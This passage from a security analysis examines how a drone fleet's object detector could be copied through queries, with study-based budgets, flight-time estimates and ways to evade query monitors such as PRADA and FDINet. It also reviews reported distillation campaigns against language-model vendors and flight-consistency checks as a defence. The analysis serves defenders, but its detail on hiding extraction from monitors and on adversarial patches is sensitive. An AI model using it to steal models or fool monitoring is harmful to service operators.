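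Transfer may also depend on guessing the right type of detector. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested patches that hide pedestrians from fixed cameras. A patch made on YOLOv5 succeeded 87.05% of the time against YOLOv2, but patches made on YOLO models succeeded only 3.81% to 29.90% of the time against Faster R-CNN, which has a different design. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that its patches transferred between these two families, so the barrier may depend on how the patch is made. An operator probably gains a little by not disclosing which detector it runs.

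A patch that works in an image file may also fail outdoors. Lian and colleagues report that their patches fooled detectors in scaled-down physical tests. Woo and Lee tested printed patches on and around a real vehicle. In image files, patches around the vehicle worked best, reducing the detector's confidence that an object was there by 85.51% on average. Outdoors, a patch on the roof worked better, reducing confidence by 66% to 80%. Woo and Lee gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector, so their results are closer to an upper limit than to what an attacker could achieve with a copy.

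An attacker who relied only on a copy might therefore choose the wrong patch. A dishonest tenant could check the patch by flying one of its own drones over the vehicle and reading the real detector's output. An outsider would have to park the vehicle under somebody else's drone and wait to see what happened.

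## How many queries a copy takes and how fast a fleet supplies them

Researchers have made working copies of street-scene and everyday-object detectors with about 700 to 25,000 queries. A tenant in the example fleet sends 216,000 frames on an ordinary day, so it is unlikely to have too few queries to copy a model, though it might not have sufficiently varied pictures.

Most of the research on how many queries a copy takes concerns classifiers. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* counts 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour, 47 of them about image classifiers, and calls the rest "rather scattered". The classifier figures give a poor estimate of the queries needed to copy a detector, because the two kinds of model return different kinds of output.

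### What a detector's answer contains

A classifier returns one answer for the whole image, either a label or a list of class probabilities. A detector returns a box and label for each object it finds, often with a score.

One query can label several objects. In *Bounding-box Watermarking*, Koda and Morikawa (2025) trained one of their copies on 4,447 everyday photographs containing 26,808 objects, or about six per photograph. Aerial images can contain many more. The public DOTA dataset averages 67 per image, although many of its images are much larger than a drone camera frame.

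The customer doesn't see every box the detector computes, because the server first applies non-maximum suppression. When several boxes of the same class overlap by more than a set amount, the server keeps only the one with the highest score.

This step limits how the attacker can train a copy. With a classifier, the attacker can train the copy to match the target's full list of probabilities. *MEAOD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) points out that this isn't possible with most detectors, because they return only the surviving boxes. The attacker has to treat those boxes as if they were labels drawn by a person. An extra box trains the copy to detect objects that aren't there, and a missing box trains it to ignore a real object.

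A detector may also return an empty list for an irrelevant picture, whereas a classifier always returns an answer. Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021), in *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, sent pictures of handwritten digits to a classifier of clothing. The copy they trained on the answers identified 66.7% of real clothing pictures correctly. The probabilities in those answers made this possible, since a digit that looks slightly more like a boot than a bag still reveals something about how the target distinguishes the two. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, used no real pictures. Their copies reached 99% and 92% of the accuracy of two small classifiers, with 2 million and 20 million queries respectively.

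Li and colleagues say that irrelevant pictures don't work against detectors, which typically return nothing for them. An attacker who lacks relevant pictures could try to generate some. Imitated Detectors, an earlier attack, used a text-to-image model for this, but Li and colleagues say that the model may draw objects badly and that its pictures lack backgrounds. Image generators have improved a good deal since then, so this may be less of an obstacle now. A dishonest tenant with 40 camera drones doesn't need to generate pictures, because the drones can take relevant ones.

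### The MEAOD experiments

Li and colleagues trained their target detectors on two public datasets, nuImages, which shows street scenes with ten classes of object, and COCO, which contains everyday photographs and from which they used 20 classes. The attacker had unlabelled images of similar scenes from other public datasets and could make 10,000 queries to a target that returned boxes, classes and scores.

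The attack spends about 6,000 queries on pictures that the unfinished copy finds difficult. For each object that the copy detects in a picture, the attacker calculates

U = C × (1 − (p_1 − p_2))² × Σ(1 − IoU_j)

C is the copy's confidence that an object is present, and p_1 and p_2 are its two highest class probabilities. IoU_j is the overlap ratio, as used in mAP@50, between the copy's best box and its j-th alternative box for the same object. The middle term is 0.81 if the copy gives an object a 50% chance of being a truck and a 40% chance of being a bus, but only 0.0049 if those chances are 95% and 2%. The attacker adds up U over the objects in each picture, queries the pictures with the highest totals, retrains the copy and starts again.

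The other 4,000 queries go to rare objects. The attacker counts how often each kind has appeared, searches the web for pictures of the scarce ones, such as traffic cones, and keeps those that best suit the task. Before training, the attacker discards boxes with low scores. The attacker also adds boxes that the copy finds consistently when a picture is enlarged or shrunk, which fills in some objects the target missed.

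The table shows each copy's mAP@50 as a percentage of the target's after 10,000 queries.

| Target | Copy | COCO, random pictures | COCO, MEAOD | nuImages, random pictures | nuImages, MEAOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv5 | 62.2% | 71.3% | 70.2% | 80.5% |
| YOLOv7 | YOLOv7 | 54.8% | 65.3% | 55.3% | 69.7% |
| YOLOv7 | YOLOv5 | 55.7% | 65.1% | 61.2% | 72.5% |
| YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | 57.7% | 64.9% | 64.8% | 74.4% |
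| Fast R-CNN | YOLOv5 | 72.2% | 80.7% | 67.0% | 85.0% |
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv7 | 62.6% | 67.9% | 61.1% | 75.5% |

MEAOD's copies reached about 65% to 85% of the target's score, compared with about 55% to 72% for copies made with randomly chosen pictures. The abstract's figure of "over 70%" holds for the average but not for five of the twelve results.

The percentages also make attacks on weak targets look better than they were. The 85% came from copying Fast R-CNN, the least accurate nuImages target, which scored 61.5 out of 100. Its copy scored 52.3, the lowest of the MEAOD copies on that dataset. The best nuImages copy scored 57.9, so the copies differed much less than the percentages suggest. The attacker's pictures probably limited the results more than the choice of target did. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that good pictures matter more to an attacker than knowing the target's design.

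They also tested the parts of the attack separately, using YOLOv5 for both models. On nuImages, choosing difficult pictures raised the score from 70.2% to 73.6%. Adding web pictures of rare objects raised it to 79.8%, and correcting the labels raised it to 80.5%. On COCO, the web pictures made no difference to the score, while correcting the labels raised it from 66.8% to 71.3%.

Li and colleagues tried budgets from 5,000 to 25,000 queries and found that additional queries helped less and less, with results levelling off at about 86% of the target's score. They link this to the attacker using up a growing share of the pictures collected. The nuImages attacker could choose from about 94,000 pictures, so an attacker with only 10,000 might well do worse with the same number of queries.

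On two graphics cards, training a copy of the YOLOv5 street-scene detector took about 28 hours, compared with about 81 hours for the original.

These experiments are a useful baseline, but they included no aerial images. They also measured accuracy rather than fidelity, so they don't show how often a copy repeats the target's mistakes. Someone who only wants to hide trucks might need fewer queries than the figures suggest, because the copies did better when the researchers tried to steal only the most common kinds of object.

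### Smaller budgets and better-matched pictures

The most recent detector results come from Koda and Morikawa, whose paper is mainly about ownership marks. Their target returned boxes and labels without scores. For comparison, they trained models on the same pictures with human labels.

| | Everyday photographs (VOC) | Traffic signs and lights | Everyday photographs (COCO subset) |
|---|---|---|---|
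| Pictures queried | 2,259 | 692 | 4,447 |
| Target's mAP@50 | 70.75 | 96.60 | 64.82 |
| Copy's mAP@50 | 67.38 | 82.41 | 52.29 |
| Model trained on human labels | 71.35 | 82.34 | 53.09 |

The copies reached between 81% and 95% of their targets' scores, with far fewer queries than MEAOD used. One likely reason is that the attacker's pictures closely resembled the target's training pictures. When Koda and Morikawa copied the VOC detector with COCO pictures instead, the copy's score fell from 67.38 to 39.55. A tenant who flies the same kind of drone over the same kind of site as the detector's owner would have well-matched pictures without trying.

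In the last row of the table, models trained on human labels performed about as well as the copies, or slightly better, which supports sceptics who would rather pay people to draw the boxes. The only benefit of querying the target in these tests was saving the labelling work. All the copies used a smaller model than the target, which may explain some of the remaining gap between the copies and the target.

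Koda and Morikawa don't say what weights their copies started from, and starting weights can greatly affect how many queries a copy needs. Zhang, Fang and Shi used 10,000 queries to copy a classifier that was 78.4% accurate. A copy that started from public weights reached 78.1%, while one of the same design that started from random weights reached only 20.1%. Against a harder target, a copy trained from random weights went from 18.1% to 77.8% when they raised the number of queries from 100,000 to a million. Public weights are easy to get for common detector designs, so an operator should assume an attacker will use them and need relatively few queries.

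### Aerial detectors and models that answer in text

No published experiment appears to show how good a copy of an aerial detector can get. The closest is in *Protecting Object Detection Models From Model Extraction Attack via Feature Space Coverage*, by Li, Pu and colleagues. The target models were trained on AI-TOD, a set of aerial images of tiny objects, and the attacker queried them with images from DOTA. But the experiment was testing a way to detect attackers, and it flagged the attacks early, when the aerial copies had reached only 7.5% to 14.3% of their targets' mAP@50.

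Street-scene copies in the same study had reached 11.5% to 12.3% when the system flagged them, which gives no reason to think that aerial detectors are much harder to copy. This is weak evidence, though, because the copies had barely begun to work and the attackers may have made different numbers of queries in each case.

Some drone software, such as the latest FlightHub 2, also uses a vision-language model, which can answer in sentences. In *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) copied a model of this kind that writes reports on chest X-rays, assuming an attacker with no medical pictures. When they sent the model ordinary photographs, it returned simple, repetitive reports that rarely mentioned a disease.

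The researchers then got better answers from the same photographs. They trained a rough copy on the repetitive reports and asked a public language model to write more varied ones. They altered each photograph slightly so that the rough copy's output moved closer to one of the new reports, then sent the altered photographs to the target.

Copies made this way reached 74% to 99% of the target's scores on measures of wording and medical content, compared with 54% to 88% for copies trained on the unaltered photographs. The copy that reached 99% was largely the same model as the target, with an ordinary public language model in place of the medical one. Copies based on a general-purpose public model reached 74% to 93%. A similar trick might stop detectors from returning empty lists for irrelevant pictures, but this experiment didn't test that.

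An attacker can also learn about one part of a vision-language model from its answers without copying the whole model. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) reports that the answers reveal how the model resizes a picture and cuts it into patches before processing it. The paper also presents manipulations that use these details to target particular model families.

### Flight time for 10,000 queries

Suppose an attacker needs B useful pictures and the drones send R frames for every useful one. At one frame every two seconds, n drones flying at the same time need

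2BR / n seconds

The table uses MEAOD's main budget of 10,000 queries. If the flying takes more than a day, the table also gives the number of days, assuming three hours of flying a day.

| Useful frames | One drone | One tenant's 40 drones | All 200 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 5.6 hours (about 2 days) | 500 seconds | 100 seconds |
| One in 10 | 56 hours (19 days) | 83 minutes | 17 minutes |
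| One in 100 | 556 hours (185 days) | 14 hours (5 days) | 2.8 hours |

Even with one useful frame in 100, a tenant's ordinary flights produce 10,000 useful pictures in five days.

If every frame is useful, 10,000 queries are less than 5% of what a tenant sends in a day. A limit that permits normal work therefore also permits 10,000 queries, whichever unit the operator counts. To make 10,000 queries take a month, the operator would have to limit the tenant to about 333 answers a day, or roughly eight per drone, which each drone would use in about 17 seconds of flying.

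Smaller query budgets can take less than half an hour. One drone could send the 692 pictures that Koda and Morikawa used for traffic signs in 23 minutes. A tenant's 40 drones could send 25,000 frames, the largest budget in the MEAOD tests, in 21 minutes.

### How much drone footage repeats itself

The top row of the table overstates what the attacker can do because successive frames from a drone are often nearly identical. Suppose a drone flies at 10 metres a second and captures a frame every two seconds, and each frame covers 100 metres of ground along its path. Each spot then appears in about five frames in a row. In three hours the drone flies 108 kilometres and captures 5,400 frames, but they show only 1,080 separate 100-metre stretches of ground, assuming it never returns to the same place.

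A patrol drone usually does return to the same ground. If it flies a 5.4-kilometre circuit 20 times, the same 5,400 frames show only 54 separate stretches, or one new view per 100 frames. The next day's patrol covers no new ground. It may still capture different vehicles, weather and light, which are useful for training a detector, but each day adds less new material. The estimate of 185 days for a single drone could therefore be far too low if the drone always flies the same circuit.

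Nobody appears to have measured how much of a drone fleet's footage would be useful for extraction, so one in 10 and one in 100 are assumptions. Tests by Li, Pu and colleagues offer some indirect support, since ordinary users' queries clustered around common features while attackers' queries were more spread out. However, they simulated the ordinary users with random samples from public datasets.

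Extra drones help a tenant copy the model only if they photograph different things. Forty drones over one rail yard might add little to what four would capture, but a tenant who works at 40 sites would collect varied images quickly.

Repetition is a much smaller problem for an attacker who can choose what to send. A dishonest tenant can record video, discard the near duplicates and submit only the rest, which takes more flying time but no more queries. The tenant can also avoid the flying by using stored or public pictures, if the gateway accepts them. The MEAOD attacker filtered pictures in a similar way, choosing 10,000 queries from the pool of 94,000, or about one in nine.

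A passive observer, such as an eavesdropper or someone reading another tenant's channel, can use only the frames the drones send. The closest comparison in MEAOD is the randomly chosen pictures, which produced copies with 55% to 72% of the target's score. Those pictures came from large public collections, so frames from a few patrol routes would probably produce a worse general detector.

The observer may only need a copy that behaves like the target in one place, though, such as a yard they plan to drive a truck through. The fleet's own frames show that yard. The loss Koda and Morikawa measured with mismatched pictures suggests that a few thousand frames of the right place could be more useful than a larger, unrelated collection.

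Near-duplicate frames can also help an attacker correct the labels. If the detector finds a truck in one frame, misses it in the next and finds it again in the third, the attacker can fill in the missing box. This is easier if the service gives each object a track number. The correction step in MEAOD similarly compares different sizes of the same picture.

### Scores, labels and alerts

How much the attacker learns from each frame also depends on how much the service returns.

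| The service returns | What one frame teaches |
|---|---|
| Boxes, labels and scores | Where each detected object is, what the detector takes it for and how confident it is |
| Boxes and labels | The same, except that a doubtful box looks like a certain one |
| Labels only | Which kinds of object the detector found, but not where |
| Alerts only | Whether the detector found anything on its alert list |

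Hiding the scores seems to protect a detector less than a classifier. A classifier's probabilities reveal something even about irrelevant pictures, and without them the attacker gets only one label per query. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025), which studies copying image classifiers, considers label-only answers the closest to real services. A detector without scores still returns every box and class. MEAOD uses the target's scores mainly to discard doubtful boxes. It chooses pictures by the copy's own uncertainty, which doesn't require the target's scores. Koda and Morikawa's copies did well without any scores. The two studies used different pictures and models, however, so they don't show exactly how much the scores help an attacker.

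Removing the boxes makes the attacker do more work. The attacker could take approximate boxes from a public detector, cut out each object and submit it separately to get the target's label. For the 4,447 COCO pictures in Koda and Morikawa's test, this would take 26,808 queries, about six times the number of pictures but only an eighth of what a tenant in the example fleet sends in a day. The method would miss objects that the public detector can't find, which may be the ones that make the target valuable.

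Alerts reveal much less. If an alert sounds on a fraction p of frames, the average information in each frame's result is at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

An alert that sounds on 1% of frames carries about 0.08 bits per frame, so 10,000 frames yield roughly 800 bits, or 100 bytes. A list of six boxes for one frame, each with one of ten labels and a position accurate to a hundredth of the frame, can hold about 180 bits. These are upper limits, since anyone looking at the picture could guess much of the answer, but the difference is very large.

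An attacker who chooses the pictures can learn more from each result. If every picture has an even chance of triggering an alert, each result gives up to one bit of information, about 12 times as much as before. The attacker could also cover part of a picture and see whether the alert stops, to find roughly where the object is.

Some alerts contain more than a yes or no. FlightHub 2's alert log, for example, would give a reader labelled pictures of what the detector found, but the reader would also need the frames that caused no alert to see what it missed.

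Restricting a service to plain alerts would therefore make it much harder to train a general copy, but honest tenants would lose the bounding boxes they need to count vehicles or follow a person. The restriction would do little to stop a tenant who only wants to test a disguise, because a plain alert is enough for that.

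## Whether an operator can tell copying from ordinary flights

An operator could look for copying by checking what the frames contain, which clients behave alike, or whether each frame fits the flight it supposedly came from. Counting frames doesn't work, because a tenant's normal traffic is large enough to hide copying. Most published tests of query monitoring used classifiers of small still images, so their results are only a rough guide to drone video.

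None of this helps against an eavesdropper, or a tenant who reads another tenant's channel, because neither sends any queries.

### Testing one client's queries

*PRADA* (2018), which appeared at a security conference in 2019, describes an early detector that later researchers still use for comparison. It examines each client separately. When image x_i arrives, the detector measures how far it is from the most similar image that client has already sent:

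d_i = the smallest value of ‖x_i − x_j‖ for all j < i

The detector then uses a standard statistical test, Shapiro–Wilk, to check whether these distances follow a bell curve. The test score is close to 1 if they do and lower if they don't, and the detector raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold δ. The owner chooses δ during a trial period with only legitimate queries, setting it as high as possible without causing a false alarm.

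Checking whether the distances between images form a single bell curve works well against attackers who repeatedly alter a few genuine images. *D-ADD* (2025) explains that these attackers mix genuine images with artificial ones, so the distances no longer form a single curve. Attackers who send ordinary photographs don't produce this pattern.

Video from ordinary flights might well fail the test. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so most distances would be tiny, with a jump whenever the camera turns or a new flight begins. The owner could lower δ until ordinary flights stopped setting off alarms, but the detector would then miss more attacks.

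Attackers can also hide their queries among useless ones. In *PRADA*, this took about nine useless queries for each useful one against a classifier of handwritten digits, and about six against a classifier of traffic signs. The extra queries are expensive for an attacker who pays per query, but a tenant who adds 10,000 chosen images to a normal day's flying already sends more than 20 ordinary frames for each one. These frames might not disguise the attack as well as queries made for that purpose.

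### Comparing queries with the training data

Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINET*, look at how the target model processes each image. The owner first picks some typical training images of each class, called anchors. When a query arrives, the model assigns it to a class, and the detector compares its intermediate features with those of that class's anchors. For layer l and anchor a_j, the distance is

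‖F_l(x) − F_l(a_j)‖

where F_l(x) is the list of numbers that layer l produces for image x. With 100 anchors and five layers, each image gets 500 distances. The owner trains a small network on the distances for the target's training images and for a set of outside images, so that it learns to tell familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones.

A single image is weak evidence of copying. With the traffic-sign classifier, up to about 44% of images from ordinary users looked suspicious when judged individually. FDINet therefore checks queries in batches and raises an alarm if the share that looks suspicious passes a threshold, which was 77% or 78% for traffic signs.

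Yao and colleagues ran six attacks of 50,000 queries against each of four classifiers, which handled everyday photographs, traffic signs, faces and skin disease. For comparison, they tested PRADA and SEAT, a 2021 detector that measures how similar a client's queries are. The table shows the share of 500-query batches that each detector flagged, as a range across the classifiers and attacks.

| Batches of | PRADA | SEAT | FDINet |
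|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copies of genuine images | 97–100% | 69–91% | 87–96% |
| Photographs from other collections | 0–39% | 0–65% | 80–100% |
| Computer-generated images | 1–34% | 75–90% | 100% |
| Honest queries (false alarms) | Up to 36% | Up to 4% | None |

Photographs from other collections are the closest match to what a dishonest tenant would send, and FDINet caught far more of these attacks than PRADA did. FDINet also needed fewer queries, catching 80% to 100% of the attacks with batches of only 50, while PRADA caught none. At that batch size, FDINet raised false alarms on up to 4.1% of honest batches.

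These results come from FDINet's developers, and the test probably favoured it. For three of the four classifiers, they trained FDINet on outside images from the same collections as the attackers' photographs, though not on the same pictures. A real operator wouldn't know which collection an attacker would use. For the face classifier, the collections were different and FDINet still caught 93% of the photograph attacks, so the advantage may not have been large.

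FDINet had lower detection rates on everyday photographs, which Yao and colleagues attribute to the partial overlap between the attacker's pictures and the target's. Atli and colleagues had a similar result with a simpler filter for unfamiliar queries. For four of their five classifiers, the filter correctly identified at least 93% of both honest and anomalous queries. For the fifth, which sorted everyday objects into 256 categories, it identified only 63% of the honest queries and 56% of the anomalous ones, probably because that classifier's own pictures were about as varied as the attacker's.

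In a drone fleet, a method that detects copying by looking for unfamiliar pictures could miss a dishonest tenant and flag an honest one. A tenant who copies the model using flights over ordinary rail yards sends pictures much like the training data. An honest tenant sends unfamiliar pictures when its drones start flying in snow or inspecting a new kind of site.

Taking a vote would also help less with video. At one frame every two seconds, 50 frames from one drone cover only 100 seconds of flight. If the drone is over a snowy field, nearly all 50 may look suspicious for the same reason. An operator could mix frames from many drones in each batch, but would then be more likely to miss a few chosen images.

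FDINet would also need some changes to work with an object detector, because it is designed for images that each belong to one class. Li, Pu and colleagues' test on aerial object detectors was closer to a drone service, but it used simulated honest users, so it doesn't measure how often real patrols would set off alarms.

### False alarms in a busy fleet

Even a low false-alarm rate would produce many false alarms in the example fleet, which sends 1.08 million frames a day, or 2,160 batches of 500. If 1% of honest batches caused an alarm, the operator would have about 22 false alarms a day, or roughly four per tenant.

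The FDINet tests produced no false alarms, but that doesn't rule out a false-alarm rate of 3%. Each attack supplied only 100 batches of 500 queries. If Yao and colleagues tested about as many batches from honest users, a true rate of 3% would still have produced no false alarms about one time in 20 (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05).

Suppose a tenant sends 10,000 attack queries in 20 batches that contain nothing else, and the detector flags 90% of the batches. That makes 18 alarms. If they all come on one day, they stand out clearly against the tenant's usual four false alarms. If the tenant spreads the batches over a month, the 18 alarms are added to about 130 false ones, and the number of false alarms would vary by about 11 from month to month by chance alone. In practice it would probably vary more, because a week of fog could affect every flight.

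Somebody has to investigate each alarm, since automatically cutting off a drone that needs the detector to fly safely could cause a crash. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes a milder response. The service returns its normal answer, but the client has to solve a computing puzzle before reading it. The puzzle gets harder the more information the service estimates the client's account has extracted. The answers stay accurate but are delayed, and a drone that has to avoid a cable can't wait. An honest tenant surveying new territory might also get harder puzzles than one who patrols the same fence every day.

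An operator could also train its own substitute on each client's answers and measure how well it performs. Yao and colleagues tested this method, called Extraction Monitor, and found that it gave high warning scores to honest clients because their queries also revealed a lot about the model. A fleet would probably have the same problem, since a client that sends 216,000 frames a day may receive enough answers to train a copy, whether or not it intends to.

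### Queries spread over several clients

An attacker can get around a limit on each client by dividing the attack among clients, but FDINet may still detect it because it can flag 50 strange pictures whoever sends them. Yao and colleagues also tried to identify which clients were working together. In a simulated service with 100 clients, of which between 2 and 20 were colluding, they reported an accuracy of over 91%.

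That figure is hard to interpret. Read literally, the paper's formula counts only pairs of the attacker's own clients, so it doesn't show how often the method would flag honest clients. If it counts every pair, then even with 20 colluders only 190 of the 4,950 pairs are colluding, and a method that never flagged any pair would be about 96% accurate.

Each simulated client also sent 50,000 queries, five times the main budget in the MEAOD experiments on copying object detectors, so the test doesn't show whether the method could link clients who each sent only a small share of an attack.

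The method sets aside clients whose queries look normal. It then compares the remaining clients in pairs, using the average distances of their images from the anchors. If a statistical test finds no significant difference between two clients, the method treats them as colluding. This groups clients by the kind of images they send, which doesn't always show who controls them. In the experiments, the method had trouble separating two different attacks that used the same images. In a fleet, two tenants who secretly pooled answers from a railway and a harbour would look quite different from each other, and their pooled data would be especially useful because it was varied.

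Yao and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how FDINet worked. These attackers evaded it by mixing attack queries with honest ones, but they had to send 2.5 to 5.8 times as many queries in total. For a 10,000-query attack, that means 25,000 to 58,000 queries, or 12% to 27% of one tenant's ordinary daily traffic. An attacking tenant wouldn't have to send extra honest queries, because its normal flights would supply them.

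Another approach altered the attack images to resemble the training data, which required some of the owner's training images. For photograph attacks on the everyday-photograph classifier, this reduced detection from at least 80% to between 32% and 64%. Yao and colleagues call the reduction slight, but it seems larger than that.

### What the queries alone cannot reveal

Better statistics can't remove the underlying limit. Let H be the distribution of an honest tenant's queries, A the distribution of an attacker's, and S the set of all query sequences that set off the alarm. The detection rate is the probability of S under A, and the false-alarm rate is its probability under H. For any alarm,

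A(S) − H(S) ≤ D(A, H)

where D is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of sequences. If the attacker's queries have the same distribution as honest ones, D is zero and the two rates must be equal. An alarm that wrongly flags 1% of honest tenants will then catch only 1% of attackers. Collecting more queries doesn't help, provided that the whole sequence follows the honest distribution.

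An attacker may not need to match ordinary queries perfectly. In a preprint that became *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer (2022) studied defences that analyse the distribution of a client's queries for signs of an attack. Karchmer calls such a defence complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers and stops them from working out the model.

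The main theorem covers models that can be represented by a reasonably small decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple questions. For these models, no defence that inspects queries and runs in a practical amount of time can both admit honest users and stop copying. The proof constructs an attack whose queries look honest to any fast test, although the attacker has secretly chosen them to learn about the model.

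The theorem relies on the cryptographic assumption that a problem called Learning Parity with Noise is hard. The problem is to recover a hidden string of bits from many clues. Each clue tells whether the sum of some of the bits is odd or even, but a random share of the clues are wrong. Cryptographers generally believe that no fast method can solve the problem, but nobody has proved this.

The result makes a general guarantee unlikely for any defence that relies only on queries. The theorem doesn't cover other evidence, such as who owns an account or where a drone was flying. Monitoring queries can still help, since many real attackers will be careless. The result also doesn't provide a practical attack on a drone detector, because detectors are large neural networks rather than small decision trees, and an attacker would have to make the disguised queries look like camera frames.

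### Coordinated accounts in the language-model cases

Companies that sell language models have published the most detailed accounts of how an owner can link clients who work together. Their evidence concerns text prompts sent through ordinary customer accounts, so it can't show how well anyone could detect copying of a drone detector.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, attributing over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The reseller with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts made the copying harder to detect by mixing it with unrelated requests from other customers.

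Anthropic gives an example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst, which would look harmless on its own. Variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of accounts. The accounts Anthropic linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Moonshot allegedly used several types of account, which made the coordination harder to see.

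OpenAI reported a more thinly spread campaign on 30 September 2026. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, about four per user. OpenAI found these users because their requests followed the same pattern, then linked related prompts to more than 15,000 users. The activity began on 1 July, and OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July.

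In another case, published in September, Anthropic accused Moonshot of sending almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. That is an average of fewer than six requests per account per day.

The NSA, CISA and FBI also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in their advisory of September 2026. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, usage beyond what a subscription normally involves, and traffic on the scale of a large company. They also recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected copiers, and want model developers, cloud providers and resellers to share information, since each may see only part of a campaign. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier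 AI Models* (2026) points out that the advisory doesn't specify who would organise the sharing or what legal protection the companies would have.

Most of these signals would be less useful to a fleet operator. An honest tenant already sends traffic on the scale of a large company's, and a new tenant may put all 40 drones to work on its first day. Two colluding tenants would normally have separate contracts and bank accounts, and ordinary aerial footage has no equivalent of a repeated prompt. The operator would still have good reason to investigate if keys from 15 drones suddenly appeared at one network address, or if two tenants submitted exactly the same saved picture. An operator with five tenants can also look into each of them, which a company with millions of customers can't do.

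### How much outsiders have checked

The accused companies and the Chinese government dispute some of the copying allegations. The White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, but Tom's Hardware reports that in July 2026 Moonshot denied having created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Business Today's *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5* quotes a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington calling the allegations "entirely unfounded".

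Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that some outside researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for the distillation claims. Hamit (2026) reports in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* that some in the industry questioned whether Fable could have been the main source of Kimi K3's abilities, because the two launched so close together. That is a reasonable objection to the claim about Fable, but it doesn't address Anthropic's earlier allegations.

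OpenAI attributed a core group of the July accounts to people associated with Moonshot, but wasn't sure that one party controlled all the accounts. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution. OpenAI told him it was withholding further information for security reasons, and it didn't disclose how often the attempts succeeded.

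Independent researchers tested services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and showed that someone could get a model to reveal another model's encrypted reasoning. OpenAI accepted that the weakness was real, and the attacks stopped working after the researchers reported them. This confirms that the method was possible, but not who used it in July or on what scale.

Just Security, a law and policy site, says that OpenAI's disclosure to a congressional committee about DeepSeek corroborates the pattern. Similar accounts from two companies with separate logs are better evidence than an account from one, though both companies compete with the firms they accuse. The three US agencies add some weight, but SecureWorld notes that they inferred the Chinese government was likely aware, without direct evidence.

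These reports are decent evidence that large groups of accounts have coordinated and that owners can sometimes find them. They don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many campaigns went unnoticed. Anthropic's February report also doesn't include the number of honest customers flagged by mistake.

### Checking frames against the flight

A fleet operator has information about incoming images that a public image service lacks. Each frame should come from a registered drone, match the drone's location, and follow from the previous frame.

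The gateway can check continuity by measuring how far the scene has moved between frames. For a camera pointing straight down, the expected shift in pixels is

s = v t N / G

where v is the drone's speed, t is the time between frames, N is the length of the image in pixels along the direction of flight, and G is the length of ground it covers. A drone flying at 10 metres a second, with a frame every two seconds and 1,000 pixels covering 100 metres, should produce a shift of 200 pixels. The other four-fifths of the scene should still be in view. An unrelated picture from a public dataset would have no overlap at all.

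The operator can also check object sizes with little extra computation, because the detector already returns them. At 10 pixels per metre, a car 4.5 metres long should appear about 45 pixels long. If the drone's reported height doubles with no change in zoom, the car should appear about half as long. A stream of saved pictures taken at different heights would quickly fail this check.

The operator can also compare frames with a map or with earlier flights over the same place, and compare the reported route with the flight plan in the fleet management system. If the drones use a mobile network, the mast each drone connects to gives a rough position that the drone's software can't easily fake. Together with hardware-bound keys, these checks would make it much harder to query the service from a laptop with stolen credentials. They would also make it harder to point a drone's camera at pictures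 on a screen, since the screen would have to show a moving scene that matched the reported flight.

Ordinary flights will also sometimes fail these checks. A pilot may turn or zoom the camera, and water or fresh snow may have too little detail for the gateway to measure movement. At 10 metres a second, a ten-second gap in the video leaves no overlap between the frames before and after it. Emergency flights may have no plan on file. The operator should therefore probably treat one failed check as a reason to look more closely, and block a drone only when several checks fail together.

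The FDINet and PRADA experiments don't indicate how well flight checks would work, because they used separate still images with no position or flight plan. An operator could test the checks by inserting attack images into some of its recorded flights, running the checks on all the recordings, and measuring how many insertions the checks caught and how many ordinary flights they flagged. The recordings should cover several seasons and pilots, since a test on one calm afternoon would understate the false alarm rate.

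### A dishonest tenant on real missions

A tenant who flies real missions and saves the model's outputs would pass all of these checks, because the video is continuous, the positions are correct and the drones are registered. Ordinary flights can also supply enough useful frames to train a copy within days.

The checks would still limit this tenant, because it could no longer submit pictures from the web or public datasets. In the MEAOD experiments on street scenes, web pictures of rare objects produced most of the attack's improvement over randomly chosen pictures. A tenant limited to its own flights would have to find such objects in the real world, which could be difficult for foreign military vehicles but easy for traffic cones.

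A tenant trying to copy the model might make detours to photograph more varied things, and the operator could ask why a railway inspector's drones keep visiting a harbour. But routes also change for ordinary reasons, and a tenant with customers in 40 towns gets plenty of variety without detours.

Saving the answers isn't suspicious either. Honest tenants keep them to document inspections and investigate incidents, and fleet management software may store them automatically. A dishonest tenant behaves differently only when it uses the saved answers to train a model, which it can do on its own computers without sending the operator another frame.

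## Whether altered answers and ownership marks protect the model

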